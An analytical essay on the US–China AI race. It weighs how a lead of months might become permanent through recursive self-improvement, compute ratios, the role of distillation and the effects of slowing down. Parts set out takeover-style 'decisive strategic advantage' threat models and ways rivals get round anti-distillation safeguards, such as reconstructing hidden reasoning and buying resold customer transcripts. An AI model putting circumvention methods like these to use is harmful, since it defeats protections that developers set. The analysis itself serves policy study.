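Accuracy also matters. Suppose 10,000 people in a country of 100 million are organising protests, and an AI monitors everyone's messages. If it identifies 99 percent of the organisers but also flags 1 percent of everyone else, the police get a list of about a million names, and only about one in a hundred is an organiser. Cutting the false alarms to 0.1 percent would shorten the list to about 110,000 names, of which one in eleven is an organiser. A government could investigate that list with far fewer officers. But a government willing to intimidate a million innocent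 people could use the less accurate model.

Better AI would probably make repression more effective. But if China is six months behind, its police get each improvement only six months later. To protect the people they watch beyond those six months, the United States would have to stop China from ever reaching the dangerous level of capability, or limit the chips available for surveillance. Chip controls might partly achieve the latter, since reading everyone's messages takes a great deal of computing power. American companies could also stop selling technology that Chinese police use, which, like chip controls, doesn't require a better model.

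A Chinese lead would be worse for people outside China if it let Beijing impose such a system on them. Doing so would take military or economic dominance as well as good surveillance software.

### How an American lead looks from elsewhere

Chinese officials make similar accusations against the United States. When the United States accused Chinese companies of distilling its models, China's commerce ministry replied that Washington was pursuing "technological hegemony" and trying to monopolise computing power, according to Global Times. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the paper that Amodei contradicts himself by asking for China's cooperation on safety while proposing to restrict its chips. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University says that if Washington wants to cooperate, China would like it to lift the restrictions.

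The Chinese government has obvious reasons to oppose chip controls, but its complaint about them has some basis, because Amodei does want to use them to widen the American lead. The government shares the fear of dependence. Chinese users reach Claude through unofficial resellers, and Chinese regulators worry about the data that leaks abroad this way.

Governments elsewhere may have reason to fear both powers. Kumari (2026) warns in *AI slow down*, published in India's *Business Standard*, that other countries could end up with systems shaped by decisions they did not make. For them, an American victory would replace one possible source of pressure with another. Many would still prefer the American one, especially if they are allies or value free speech, but having two or more good suppliers would give them more room to bargain than a clear victory for either power.

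### Power inside the winning country

An American lead could also be dangerous for Americans. Kumari reports that Sam Altman has named two main risks from AI: losing control of the systems and too much power in the hands of one person or company. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya has accused Amodei of proposing to concentrate that kind of power in Anthropic.

Governments pose a similar danger. Axios noted in 2025 that many Americans saw their government as increasingly authoritarian, and that Trump's attempts to dictate the political slant of AI products made it harder to present American AI as the free alternative. Anthropic's point about human enforcers also applies to an elected president. A president who wanted to ignore a court or cancel an election would need officials and soldiers to cooperate, but would need fewer of them if AI could do their jobs.

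Americans have courts, elections and a free press to restrain such a president, which is a good reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one. Those protections would be weaker if a government rushed AI into its police and armed forces without rules on who could give it orders and who could refuse them. Congress could write those rules whether the American lead over China was two months or twenty months.

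## Whether a lead of months could become permanent

A country some months behind in AI can often recover its losses, unless the leader makes catching up impossible. Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to mean a lead in technology and other resources large enough for "complete world domination", as quoted by Mateusz.

Being much stronger than everyone else may not be enough to meet Bostrom's definition. Mateusz's extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants live with Stone Age tools and have violently resisted every attempt at contact. No modern state has been able to change how they live by means it would consider morally acceptable. Nobody has much to gain from the island, so the example is weak evidence about what a determined conqueror could do, but it does suggest that the definition is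 hard to meet.

Supporters of racing often use milder phrases. Amodei has written of "robust military superiority", which Mateusz treats as the same idea. But the two can differ. A country might be able to win any conventional war with China and still be unable to stop China from training its own models, in which case its superiority might last only until China had finished training them.

### The steps from a lead to dominance

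For a lead of a few months to become permanent, as the dominance doctrine predicts, five things have to happen.

1. AI systems take over AI research. They have to do nearly all of it, including deciding which ideas to pursue, because the work left to people will limit the pace.
2. Progress speeds up, and continues to do so. Each improvement has to add more research capacity than the next improvement requires.
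3. The leader pulls away. Its rival must be unable to steal or copy the new systems, or must lack the chips to run them.
4. The leader turns better software into power. It needs uses that work within months, such as cyberattacks, or a way to build factories and weapons much faster than anyone does now.
5. The leader stops others from catching up. It needs the means to do this to a country with nuclear weapons, and a government willing to try.

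If any step fails, the lead may still be valuable, but the follower gets another chance.

### When improvement feeds on itself

The idea behind the first two steps dates back to at least 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that once somebody had built a machine cleverer than people, there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (recounted in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*). In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) dispute that certainty. Even if machines do all the research, they argue, progress can slow down because good ideas get harder to find.

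Suppose AI systems do all the research at a company with a fixed number of chips. Each time they double the efficiency of their own software, the same chips can do twice as much research each month. The first doubling takes six months. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes four and a half months and the third less than three and a half. If each requires 2.5 times as much, the second takes seven and a half months and the third more than nine. So even when AI systems do all the research, progress can speed up or slow down, depending on how much more work each doubling requires.

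In this example, progress accelerates if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the one before. Economists usually express this threshold through the return to research, r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the capacity to do research, while the work needed for the next doubling grows by a factor of 2^(1/r). Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1.

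*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar threshold as a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. Above 1, small improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next. A laboratory could cross this threshold before anyone noticed faster progress, and it could also progress rapidly without crossing it, for example by buying more chips.

Some of the best-known people in the field think the threshold may be within reach. In *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Alan Chan, Christoph Winter, Andrew Barto and colleagues (2026) warn that such an explosion could turn modest leads into decisive ones. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. According to Dong Jing's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*,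 an account in the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, they draw on historical data from three areas of AI research, where the central estimates of r run from about 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that if similar returns persist after full automation, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

Progress accelerates much faster if r is 1.9 than if it is 1.2. If twice the research effort does twice the work, an r of 1.9 makes each doubling take about 72 percent as long as the last. Progress is then ten times faster after seven doublings, when software is about 130 times as efficient as at the start. At 1.2, each doubling takes 89 percent as long, and reaching tenfold speed takes about twenty doublings, or a millionfold gain in efficiency. Both values count as an explosion in theory, but at 1.2 software could reach a limit long before progress had sped up much.

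### Chips and experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and most tests take computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. If a project takes five weeks of thinking and coding and then five weeks of experiments, an AI that did the thinking and coding instantly would only halve the time. To make the project ten times faster, it would also have to cut the experiments to one week, perhaps by choosing fewer or smaller ones.

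Better algorithms may need more chips. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that past improvements have helped large training runs much more than small ones. In the extreme case, a laboratory that automated its research would soon have many excellent ideas it could not use until it had more computing power. They also note that researchers may have developed methods for large runs because they expected to have more chips. With a fixed supply, researchers might have looked for different methods.

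AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls by about half, and even a large further improvement to that process would hardly help. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can improve the other process too.

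None of these bottlenecks is certain to hold. In a note published by METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, two researchers who co-wrote the paper review the evidence for each bottleneck and find it less than overwhelming. They say they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". If chips are the bottleneck, the country with more of them has an advantage that its rival cannot remove by stealing an idea.

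### How much AI research AI already does

Alan Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26 percent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

The 26 percent figure also doesn't show how much faster research goes. If AI did that share of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the company's research would go about 1.35 times as fast. For it to go ten times as fast, AI would have to do at least 90 percent of the work. The real gain might be larger than this calculation suggests, because AI also helps with the work that people lead.

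Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Its *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that no AI can yet design its own successor without human help, and that this may never happen. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, published in September 2026, Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, AI is taking over a growing share of the routine work without getting much better at the part that limits progress. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* offers one reason to expect this, arguing that as a laboratory adds AI agents and compute to a problem, more of the agents' work is repetition or waste. It therefore predicts steady progress instead of an explosion.

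Some evidence supports the other side, even on judgement, which many people expected to remain a human strength. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. That shows how much OpenAI now values AI coders, but a company can devote a lot of compute to a tool before it knows what it will gain.

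Cunningham and colleagues put several of these pieces together into one test. Acceleration sustains itself if the following product is greater than 1:

return to research × response of research to better AI × response of AI to better algorithms

The calculation uses 1 for the return to research, because the efficiency of algorithms and the resources going into research have both roughly tripled each year. It uses 6.5 for the response of AI to better algorithms, a figure that comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The remaining number then has to be above about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least about 15 percent. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

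They estimate the actual gain at about 9 percent per point. Models had improved by about 16 points since early 2025 when Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which is about 9 percent per point, compounded. They think the staff probably exaggerated. If productivity only doubled, the gain was about 4 percent per point.

This is mildly reassuring, but small changes to the inputs reverse the result. If the return to research is 1.9, the top of the range in the Hinton and Bengio paper, rather than 1, the threshold falls from 15 percent to about 8 percent, below the estimated gain of 9 percent. That estimate is also an average over more than a year. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, it amounts to about 19 percent per point, above even the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. Their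 test therefore cannot settle whether self-sustaining acceleration has begun, but it identifies figures that AI companies could publish to help settle it, such as how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and AI workers.

Forecasters were sceptical a year earlier. In a METR study in August 2025, experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among superforecasters. Both groups answered before most of the evidence from 2026 existed. The Hinton and Bengio paper expresses more concern, but according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), it also names limited hardware, the difficulty of full automation and diminishing returns as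 things that could prevent an intelligence explosion.

### Seven months at ten times the speed

Suppose the leader is seven months ahead when its research becomes ten times faster. The follower continues at the ordinary pace and needs seven months to reach the point where the leader's acceleration began. By then the leader has made as much progress as would ordinarily take 70 months. That is a little less than the time between GPT-3, a 2020 model that struggled to write short programs, and GPT-6 Astra. If the leader's hacking abilities were that far ahead, the follower's defences might be close to useless.

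Now the follower's research becomes ten times faster too. It covers the next 70 months of progress in seven months, while the leader makes another 70, so the follower is still seven months behind, as it was at the start. The same is true if progress keeps accelerating, as long as both sides have the same resources and the follower goes through the same stages. The feedback loop means that each month of the lead represents far more progress, but it doesn't make the lead last any longer.

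The table shows how changing one assumption affects this example. The gaps are in months of ordinary progress, counted from the moment the leader's research speeds up.

| What happens | Gap after 7 months | Gap after 19 months |
|---|---|---|
| The follower reaches tenfold speed seven months after the leader | 70 | 70 |
| AI makes research only twice as fast, for both countries | 14 | 14 |
| The follower copies enough to advance at twice the ordinary pace until its own research speeds up | 35 | 35 |
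| The follower steals the leader's model after three months and can use it equally well | 0 | 0 |
| The follower has fewer chips and reaches only fivefold speed | 70 | 130 |
| Progress stops for everyone after 100 months' worth of improvement | 70 | 0 |

Only the case with fewer chips produces a gap that keeps growing. The American advantage in compute, which Parrack puts at about nine to one, therefore matters more to a permanent lead than a month or two of research. But a month's lead matters more when AI takes over AI research than it does today. If the lead at that point is six months instead of seven, the gap is 60 months of progress instead of 70. This is the best argument for guarding even a short lead just before the takeover. The argument is much weaker years beforehand, when the lead may change several times.

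A rival state could realistically catch up by stealing the leader's model. *Against racing to AGI* uses a five-level scale of security on which only the top level can withstand a priority operation by a well-equipped state. In 2025 AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three, and reaching the higher levels would take much longer than a few months. A rival that stole a single copy of the model would have everything the leader had learned up to that day. It would still need enough chips to run the model and people skilled enough to improve it, so a country with few chips could close the whole gap in a day and then start falling behind again.

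Rivals may find it harder than they do now to copy a leader's best model by distillation, because the leader could keep that model for its own research instead of selling access. The leader would then lose revenue, and perhaps some of the money for its next chips.

### Turning better software into power

Seventy months of progress in AI would not necessarily bring 70 months of progress in submarines. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is most likely at first in tasks that a computer can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics. An AI might then improve enormously at those tasks while remaining mediocre at running a shipyard or judging what a foreign government will do.

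Suppose the leader's AI designs a new weapon one month after the acceleration begins, and factories need 36 months to produce it in quantity. The leader has the weapon in month 37. The follower's AI reaches the same design in month eight, and if its factories are equally fast, it has the weapon in month 44, so only the leader has it for seven months. But if the follower's factories need only 28 months, it has the weapon in month 36, a month before the leader. Since China is strong in manufacturing, an American lead in design might matter less than a Chinese one.

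The example would change if AI also made factories much faster to build. Many researchers expect a speedup of this kind. Rendall and colleagues cite a large 2023 survey of AI experts, more than half of whom saw at least an even chance that technology in general would advance more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers could produce a century's progress in a decade, even without a feedback loop and even if the world stopped adding computing power.

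If they are right, power could shift very quickly even if no one meets the feedback condition. But without that feedback loop, or a large difference in resources, the follower would get the same boost some months later. Faster factories would also help both countries, so shortening production from 36 months to six would not change the seven-month gap between their weapons. It would, however, give the follower less warning and less time to find a countermeasure.

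*Against racing to AGI* raises a related doubt about how large a gap must be for one country to dominate another. It uses a hypothetical in which AI advances through numbered levels, and a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Many predictions of dominance compare a future superintelligence with today's armies and computers, but a country seven months behind would have much better ones. On the tenfold assumption, that country could still be many levels behind, so the doubt is strongest if the acceleration is mild.

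### Stopping everyone else

Finally, the leader has to use its advantage before the follower catches up. Mateusz complains that people who favour racing rarely explain what the United States should do at this point. To stop China for good, it would have to destroy or take control of Chinese data centres and chip factories, then keep China from rebuilding them. A cyberattack might shut them down for a while. Destroying them with missiles would mean attacking a nuclear power.

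The government would also have only about seven months to learn what one of its companies had built, come to trust the AI's advice and decide on an extraordinary use of force. A democracy might well hesitate until the chance had passed, but a dictatorship might not, which is a reason to fear a Chinese lead more than an American one.

A country that expected permanent defeat could sabotage or attack the leader's data centres before the gap became too large. *Against racing to AGI* argues that such attempts are likely and that a leader probably could not prevent them at present.

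A leader might instead offer its rival a share of the benefits if the rival accepts limits on its own AI. This would need less force, but the rival would have reason to refuse if it expected to catch up in a few months.

### The atomic monopoly of 1945–49

Drexel notes that many developers of the atomic bomb expected it to give their country a lasting advantage. The American monopoly ended after four years, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Soviet spies inside the American programme had helped it build the bomb sooner.

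This history gives reason to doubt that a lead in AI would be permanent. The Soviet Union had strong scientists, stolen designs, and a government willing to commit almost any resources. It also knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known when they started. A country a few months behind in AI would have similar advantages, and a model is easier to steal than a bomb because a thief can simply copy it. Drexel therefore thinks that neither the United States nor China is likely to keep a lead large enough for dominance.

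The comparison is less helpful on the most important point, because an atomic bomb could not design a better bomb. American scientists had to make each improvement themselves, and their head start did not make them any faster. In the example of tenfold speed, a seven-month lead amounts to almost six years of ordinary progress, which is longer than the American monopoly lasted. If AI starts to speed up its own development in this way, the Soviet Union's success in catching up is weak evidence about whether China could.

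American leaders also chose not to start a war to prevent a Soviet bomb. Their restraint is evidence that a country can have a large advantage without trying to make it permanent, but a more ruthless government might have acted differently. Dan Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute article, doubts that a monopoly would last but makes an exception for an advantage that is "decisive immediately". Cyberattack is the most plausible way to gain one that quickly, since it requires the least building. An attack would have to disable the rival's present systems and prevent it from repairing them or training new ones for longer than the number of months it was behind.

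## What slowing down would do to the American lead

Amodei accepts that the size of the American lead limits how far the United States can slow down. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes his warning that if democracies slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed "will pull ahead". On this reasoning, a country seven months ahead can slow down by at most seven months without falling behind.

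Slowing down would shorten the American lead by the length of the delay if Chinese laboratories advanced at the same speed whatever American ones did, but ChinaTalk argues that they don't. It compares them to a cyclist who is drafting, or riding close behind the leader to meet less wind and keep up with less effort. In AI, drafting includes distillation and every other way a follower gains because someone else went first, such as reading about techniques that work, buying training data after the price has fallen, or stealing a model. If American laboratories slow down, Chinese ones have less to gain from following them and may slow down too.

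### How long is the lead?

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Most estimates of this kind are backward-looking. Researchers take the best Chinese model's score and find when an American model first reached it. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, the time China will need to match today's best American model. Anyone planning a slowdown would want to know the forward-looking gap, but it is a forecast that depends on guesses about chips, talent and how much AI speeds up research.

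The backward-looking gap also fluctuates because companies release models only every few weeks or months. Suppose the American frontier improves steadily, and a Chinese company releases a model every six months that is four months behind on the day it appears. Just before the next release, that model is ten months behind. The gap averages seven months, but a reporter could accurately put it at four or ten, depending on the date.

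The choice of test matters at least as much. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment compared results on public tests with results on tests that their makers keep secret. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Chinese models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the secret ones. Ihle suspects that Chinese laboratories train towards the public questions, possibly without meaning to. This is a good reason to trust the longer figures more.

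Stanford's AI Index for 2026 seems to show a much closer race. According to War on the Rocks, it found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models on Arena had narrowed from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent. Arena is a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. This gap can't be converted into months without knowing how fast the scores are rising. People voting on everyday questions may also be unable to tell two good models apart, even if only one of them could break into a secure network. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached the top of Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of its launch, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. But Chris McGuire writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that American and British government testers judged it about six months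 behind in cyber capabilities.

Government estimates are close to Epoch's average. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* cites a British government assessment that leading Chinese open-weight models are about eight months behind, which matches NIST's figure for DeepSeek. AISI's estimate of four to seven months is based only on cyber tests.

All of these figures date models from their public release. ChinaTalk estimates that this understates the lead by about two months, because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. The two-month figure is one writer's estimate, but release dates probably do understate the lead. For a slowdown in research, the lead inside the laboratories matters more than the lead in released models, because laboratories can use their unreleased models to build the next ones.

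The latest evidence suggests a somewhat longer lead. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that Epoch had found a gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and that the gap could reach nine months. On the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model 47. Part of that difference comes from a recent change to the index's tests, which lowered Chinese scores slightly.

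### How much more computing power does America have?

Estimates of American compute range from about three times China's to about fifty times. Much of the range comes from counting different things. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gave the United States 74 percent of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14 percent, a little over five to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the ratio at roughly ten to one. Parrack uses nine to one for the two countries and about 3.5 to one for a leading American laboratory and a Chinese counterpart. ChinaTalk cites a figure of 16 to one from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. The highest estimate, from 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, compares how much computing power each country makes.

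| American advantage | What it compares | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 1 (Parrack) | One leading American laboratory and a Chinese counterpart | How fast each can do research |
| 5 to 1 (Just Security) | High-end AI compute in the two countries, 2025 | How much AI each country can run |
| 9 to 1 (Parrack) | AI compute in the two countries, 2026 | How much AI each country can run |
| 16 to 1 (ChinaTalk, from IFP) | Top American laboratories and Chinese ones, including compute the Chinese rent abroad | How far ahead American models should be |
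| 50 to 1 (80,000 Hours) | AI computing power that each country makes | How China would fare without foreign chips |

Parrack's two figures are compatible if Chinese compute is more concentrated than American compute. For example, if five American companies shared nine units equally and one Chinese company held half of China's single unit, each American company would have 3.6 times as much as the Chinese one. With the IFP ratio, the American companies would share 16 units and each would have 6.4 times as much, which is harder to reconcile with 3.5 to one. The choice of companies could explain some of the difference. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts OpenAI's share of the world's advanced compute at 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek's at barely 1 percent, a ratio of at least five to one.

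### Turning chips into months

IFP estimates that 16 times the compute should put American models about 13 months ahead, based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past. Researchers often make such estimates using effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better software. If software becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can do with one chip what used to take two.

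Suppose effective compute at the frontier doubles at regular intervals. A laboratory with half as many chips then reaches each level of capability one interval later. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it gives a lead of 13 months, each doubling adds 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. Halving American research compute would therefore shorten the lead by 3.25 months. This rule is a reconstruction of IFP's reasoning, but it fits another of the published figures. 80,000 Hours compares the benefit of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That is two doublings, or 6.5 months, which matches IFP's estimate of the time distillation recovers.

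The conversion could easily be off by a lot. A LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, proposes that the compute needed to match an existing model falls about 60-fold in a year. At that rate, a 16-fold disadvantage sets a follower back only about eight months, and each halving of compute about two. A critic replied that this result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose makers used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later developers could match those models with far less compute without having discovered much. Even if the critic is right, a follower may still find that kind of model easy to catch.

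Using a compute ratio of 3.5 to one instead of 16 to one makes a bigger difference. At 3.25 months per doubling, a 3.5-fold advantage is worth about six months, roughly America's actual lead. Chinese laboratories could then have reached their current position without copying. At nine to one, compute alone would give America a lead of about ten months, and copying would reduce it by three or four. The case for thinking that China depends heavily on American models therefore rests partly on IFP's ratio being right.

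### How much of China's progress is copied?

Copying helps most with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. American companies now spend more than half of their computing resources on such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Most of that computing is used for the attempts, so a follower who can buy a worked solution from the finished model avoids paying for the failed ones. CNAS (2026), another think tank, adds that a developer can copy particular skills by choosing what to ask the model and how often.

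IFP based its 6.5-month figure partly on experiments by DeepSeek. In one, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its own strongest model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. This shows that distillation can work very well when the student model is much less capable than its teacher, but it is weaker evidence about a student that is already almost as good. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which draws on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, notes that developers who use distillation still need advanced computing power.

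Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk puts the total a little higher than IFP does, since followers also benefit from cheaper data, published ideas and theft. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not draft at all. Ideas alone can travel quickly, and knowing that something can be done is often enough to make others try it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with little public information.

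A gap in compute could by itself keep Chinese models a steady distance behind American ones. On IFP's figures, if China always had a sixteenth of America's compute, it would always be 13 months behind, even if it copied nothing. This weakens the argument in America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, which treats the steady arrival of Chinese models a few months after American ones as evidence of copying.

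Several people who follow Chinese laboratories closely think that Washington exaggerates how much distillation helps them. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, grants that text from frontier models is an excellent way to start teaching a model to reason, but denies that it is the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examines what the accused companies used Claude for and finds the likely impact very mixed. A second War on the Rocks article credits DeepSeek's January 2025 breakthrough mainly to a change in its reinforcement learning, and predicts that an end to distillation would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress. Most of this is compatible with ChinaTalk's account, because a country that closes half the gap by copying must still do a great deal of good research to stay within 13 months of the leader.

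### A test now under way

American companies made copying their models much harder in autumn 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who collect answers to train their own models. Anthropic says its measures have cut the data these customers collect by 90 to 99 percent, and it may give up 5 to 7 percent of its revenue as a result. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 percent of attempts and now succeed in fewer than 1 percent.

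Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* quotes an unnamed source who blames the delay partly on the new safeguards. If copying gives Chinese models half a year, they should fall visibly further behind during 2027, but if it gives them little, the gap should stay about the same.

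A rule that took effect on 19 November complicates the test by restricting Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot, which rents much of its computing power abroad, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. But the rule and the safeguards against distillation should affect different kinds of release. Kyle Chan told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that the safeguards affect post-training, the later stage that improves a model's skills and produces most intermediate releases. A shortage of compute mainly affects the very large initial training run for a new flagship. So a slump in small updates to existing Chinese models would suggest that distillation had mattered a lot.

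Anthropic also expects attackers to find ways round the safeguards. ChinaTalk reports that some of the unofficial resellers who give Chinese users access to Claude also sell their customers' questions and answers as training data. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Coding is the hardest skill for American companies to protect. A model working as a programmer has to edit files and run tests on the customer's own computer, so the customer can record every action even when the reasoning behind it is hidden. In the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February, a single campaign aimed at this kind of coding accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges. Coding is also the skill that most helps a rival build its next model, because AI research is mostly software work.

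### If American laboratories did less research

ChinaTalk examines two kinds of slowdown. In one, the government or the companies limit what goes into research, for example by capping compute or restricting the use of AI to automate it. ChinaTalk concludes that this would erase a sizable part of the American lead but probably not all of it, since capability rises slowly with compute.

The effect on the lead depends on how much of the gap copying recovers. The table gives leads in months, starting from 6.5 and applying 3.25 months per halving. One column assumes that copying always recovers 6.5 months, and another assumes that it recovers half of whatever gap exists.

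| American research compute | Lead from compute alone | Lead if copying recovers up to 6.5 months | Lead if copying recovers half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level (16 to 1) | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Half (8 to 1) | 9.75 | 3.25 | 4.9 |
| A quarter (4 to 1) | 6.5 | 0 | 3.25 |
| An eighth (2 to 1) | 3.25 | 0 | 1.6 |

The zeros are the lowest possible values because copying can help a follower catch up with the leader but not overtake it. Halving research compute leaves America ahead whether or not copying weakens. Cutting it to a quarter eliminates the lead if copying keeps its full value, and halves the lead if copying weakens.

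Parrack instead estimates research speed. With 3.5 times the compute, he calculates, a laboratory does research only about 1.9 times as fast, because extra researchers and experiments can't all usefully work in parallel. Speed therefore grows roughly with the square root of compute, so an American laboratory with that advantage could halve its research compute and still go about 1.3 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart. It could match the Chinese pace with less than a third of its compute and use the rest for safety, security or customers.

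Epoch's measurements show that the lead has not grown nearly as fast as Parrack's figure alone would imply. A laboratory that works 1.9 times as fast as its rival should extend its lead by nearly 11 months in a year. Copying is the obvious explanation for how the rival kept up, although more efficient Chinese methods would have the same effect.

Suppose American laboratories make a month of progress each month, Chinese laboratories would make half a month on their own, and copying closes a thirteenth of the remaining gap each month. With a gap of 6.5 months, copying supplies the missing half month and the lead stays constant. If American laboratories then slow down by a quarter, the lead shrinks, but China slows as well because it has less to copy. The lead is 4.5 months after one year and 3.7 after two, and it never falls below 3.25. If China kept its original pace instead, the lead would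 fall to 3.5 months after one year and half a month after two.

Copying weakens only gradually in this example, because a slowdown doesn't withdraw models already on sale. Chinese laboratories would begin with more than half a year of American progress to learn from. Over the first six months, the slowdown would take about 1.2 months off the lead, compared with 1.5 if China kept its pace. Amodei's simple rule is therefore nearly right for short slowdowns and too pessimistic for long ones. But if American laboratories slowed to half speed, which is China's own pace in the example, the lead would shrink towards zero.

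### If companies held finished models back

In ChinaTalk's other case, laboratories keep building at full speed but test new models for longer before releasing them. ChinaTalk does not call this pacing, because capabilities inside the laboratories grow as fast as before. According to ChinaTalk, the true American lead would probably hold and might even widen, since Chinese companies would have to wait longer for each model they want to copy.

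In the example above, an extra six-month delay before every release lets Chinese companies catch up with the public American models, shrinking the visible lead to about a month and a half by the end of the first six months. The true lead grows to about seven and a half months over the same period, because America keeps working while China is running out of things to copy. If the delay became permanent, the true lead would eventually reach 12.5 months and the visible lead would return to 6.5.

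This assumes that China copies only from products on sale. Spies can also steal unreleased models, and engineers share what they know with people outside the company. The longer a company withholds its best model, the more its lead depends on keeping that model secret.

The government would also have to tolerate six months of headlines about China catching up. Qian argues that American anxiety about China already has little to do with measurements, and that people in Washington take Chinese patents, power stations or robots as signs that China is winning at frontier AI. A visible lead of only six weeks would make that anxiety worse, even if the US had a much better model that wasn't public. Customers might also leave. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred non-Americans from using Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone, which gave users a reason to look at GLM-5.2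 just as it came out. ChinaTalk accepts that delays would hurt American companies but doubts that all of the lost revenue would go to Chinese ones.

mtslive's *America First* made an early version of this argument and admitted that it was speculation. It suggested measuring what share of any foreign release builds on the public capabilities of American models. Nobody seems to publish such a figure, and it would do more to settle the matter than another ranking.

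### How the calculation could go wrong

**China could pool its chips.** Parrack himself points out that his nine-to-one ratio matters less if American compute is split among rivals and Chinese compute isn't. AI Futures Project imagines China holding 15 percent of the world's advanced compute and putting two thirds of it into one national project. That project would have as much compute as OpenAI at the top of its range, and an American laboratory with no compute advantage couldn't slow down without falling behind. At Parrack's nine-to-one ratio, China would have less to pool. If it had 8 percent of the world's compute, two thirds would be just over 5 percent, close to the bottom of OpenAI's range. China would also have to take chips from companies that use them to serve customers, and get Nvidia and Huawei processors to work together.

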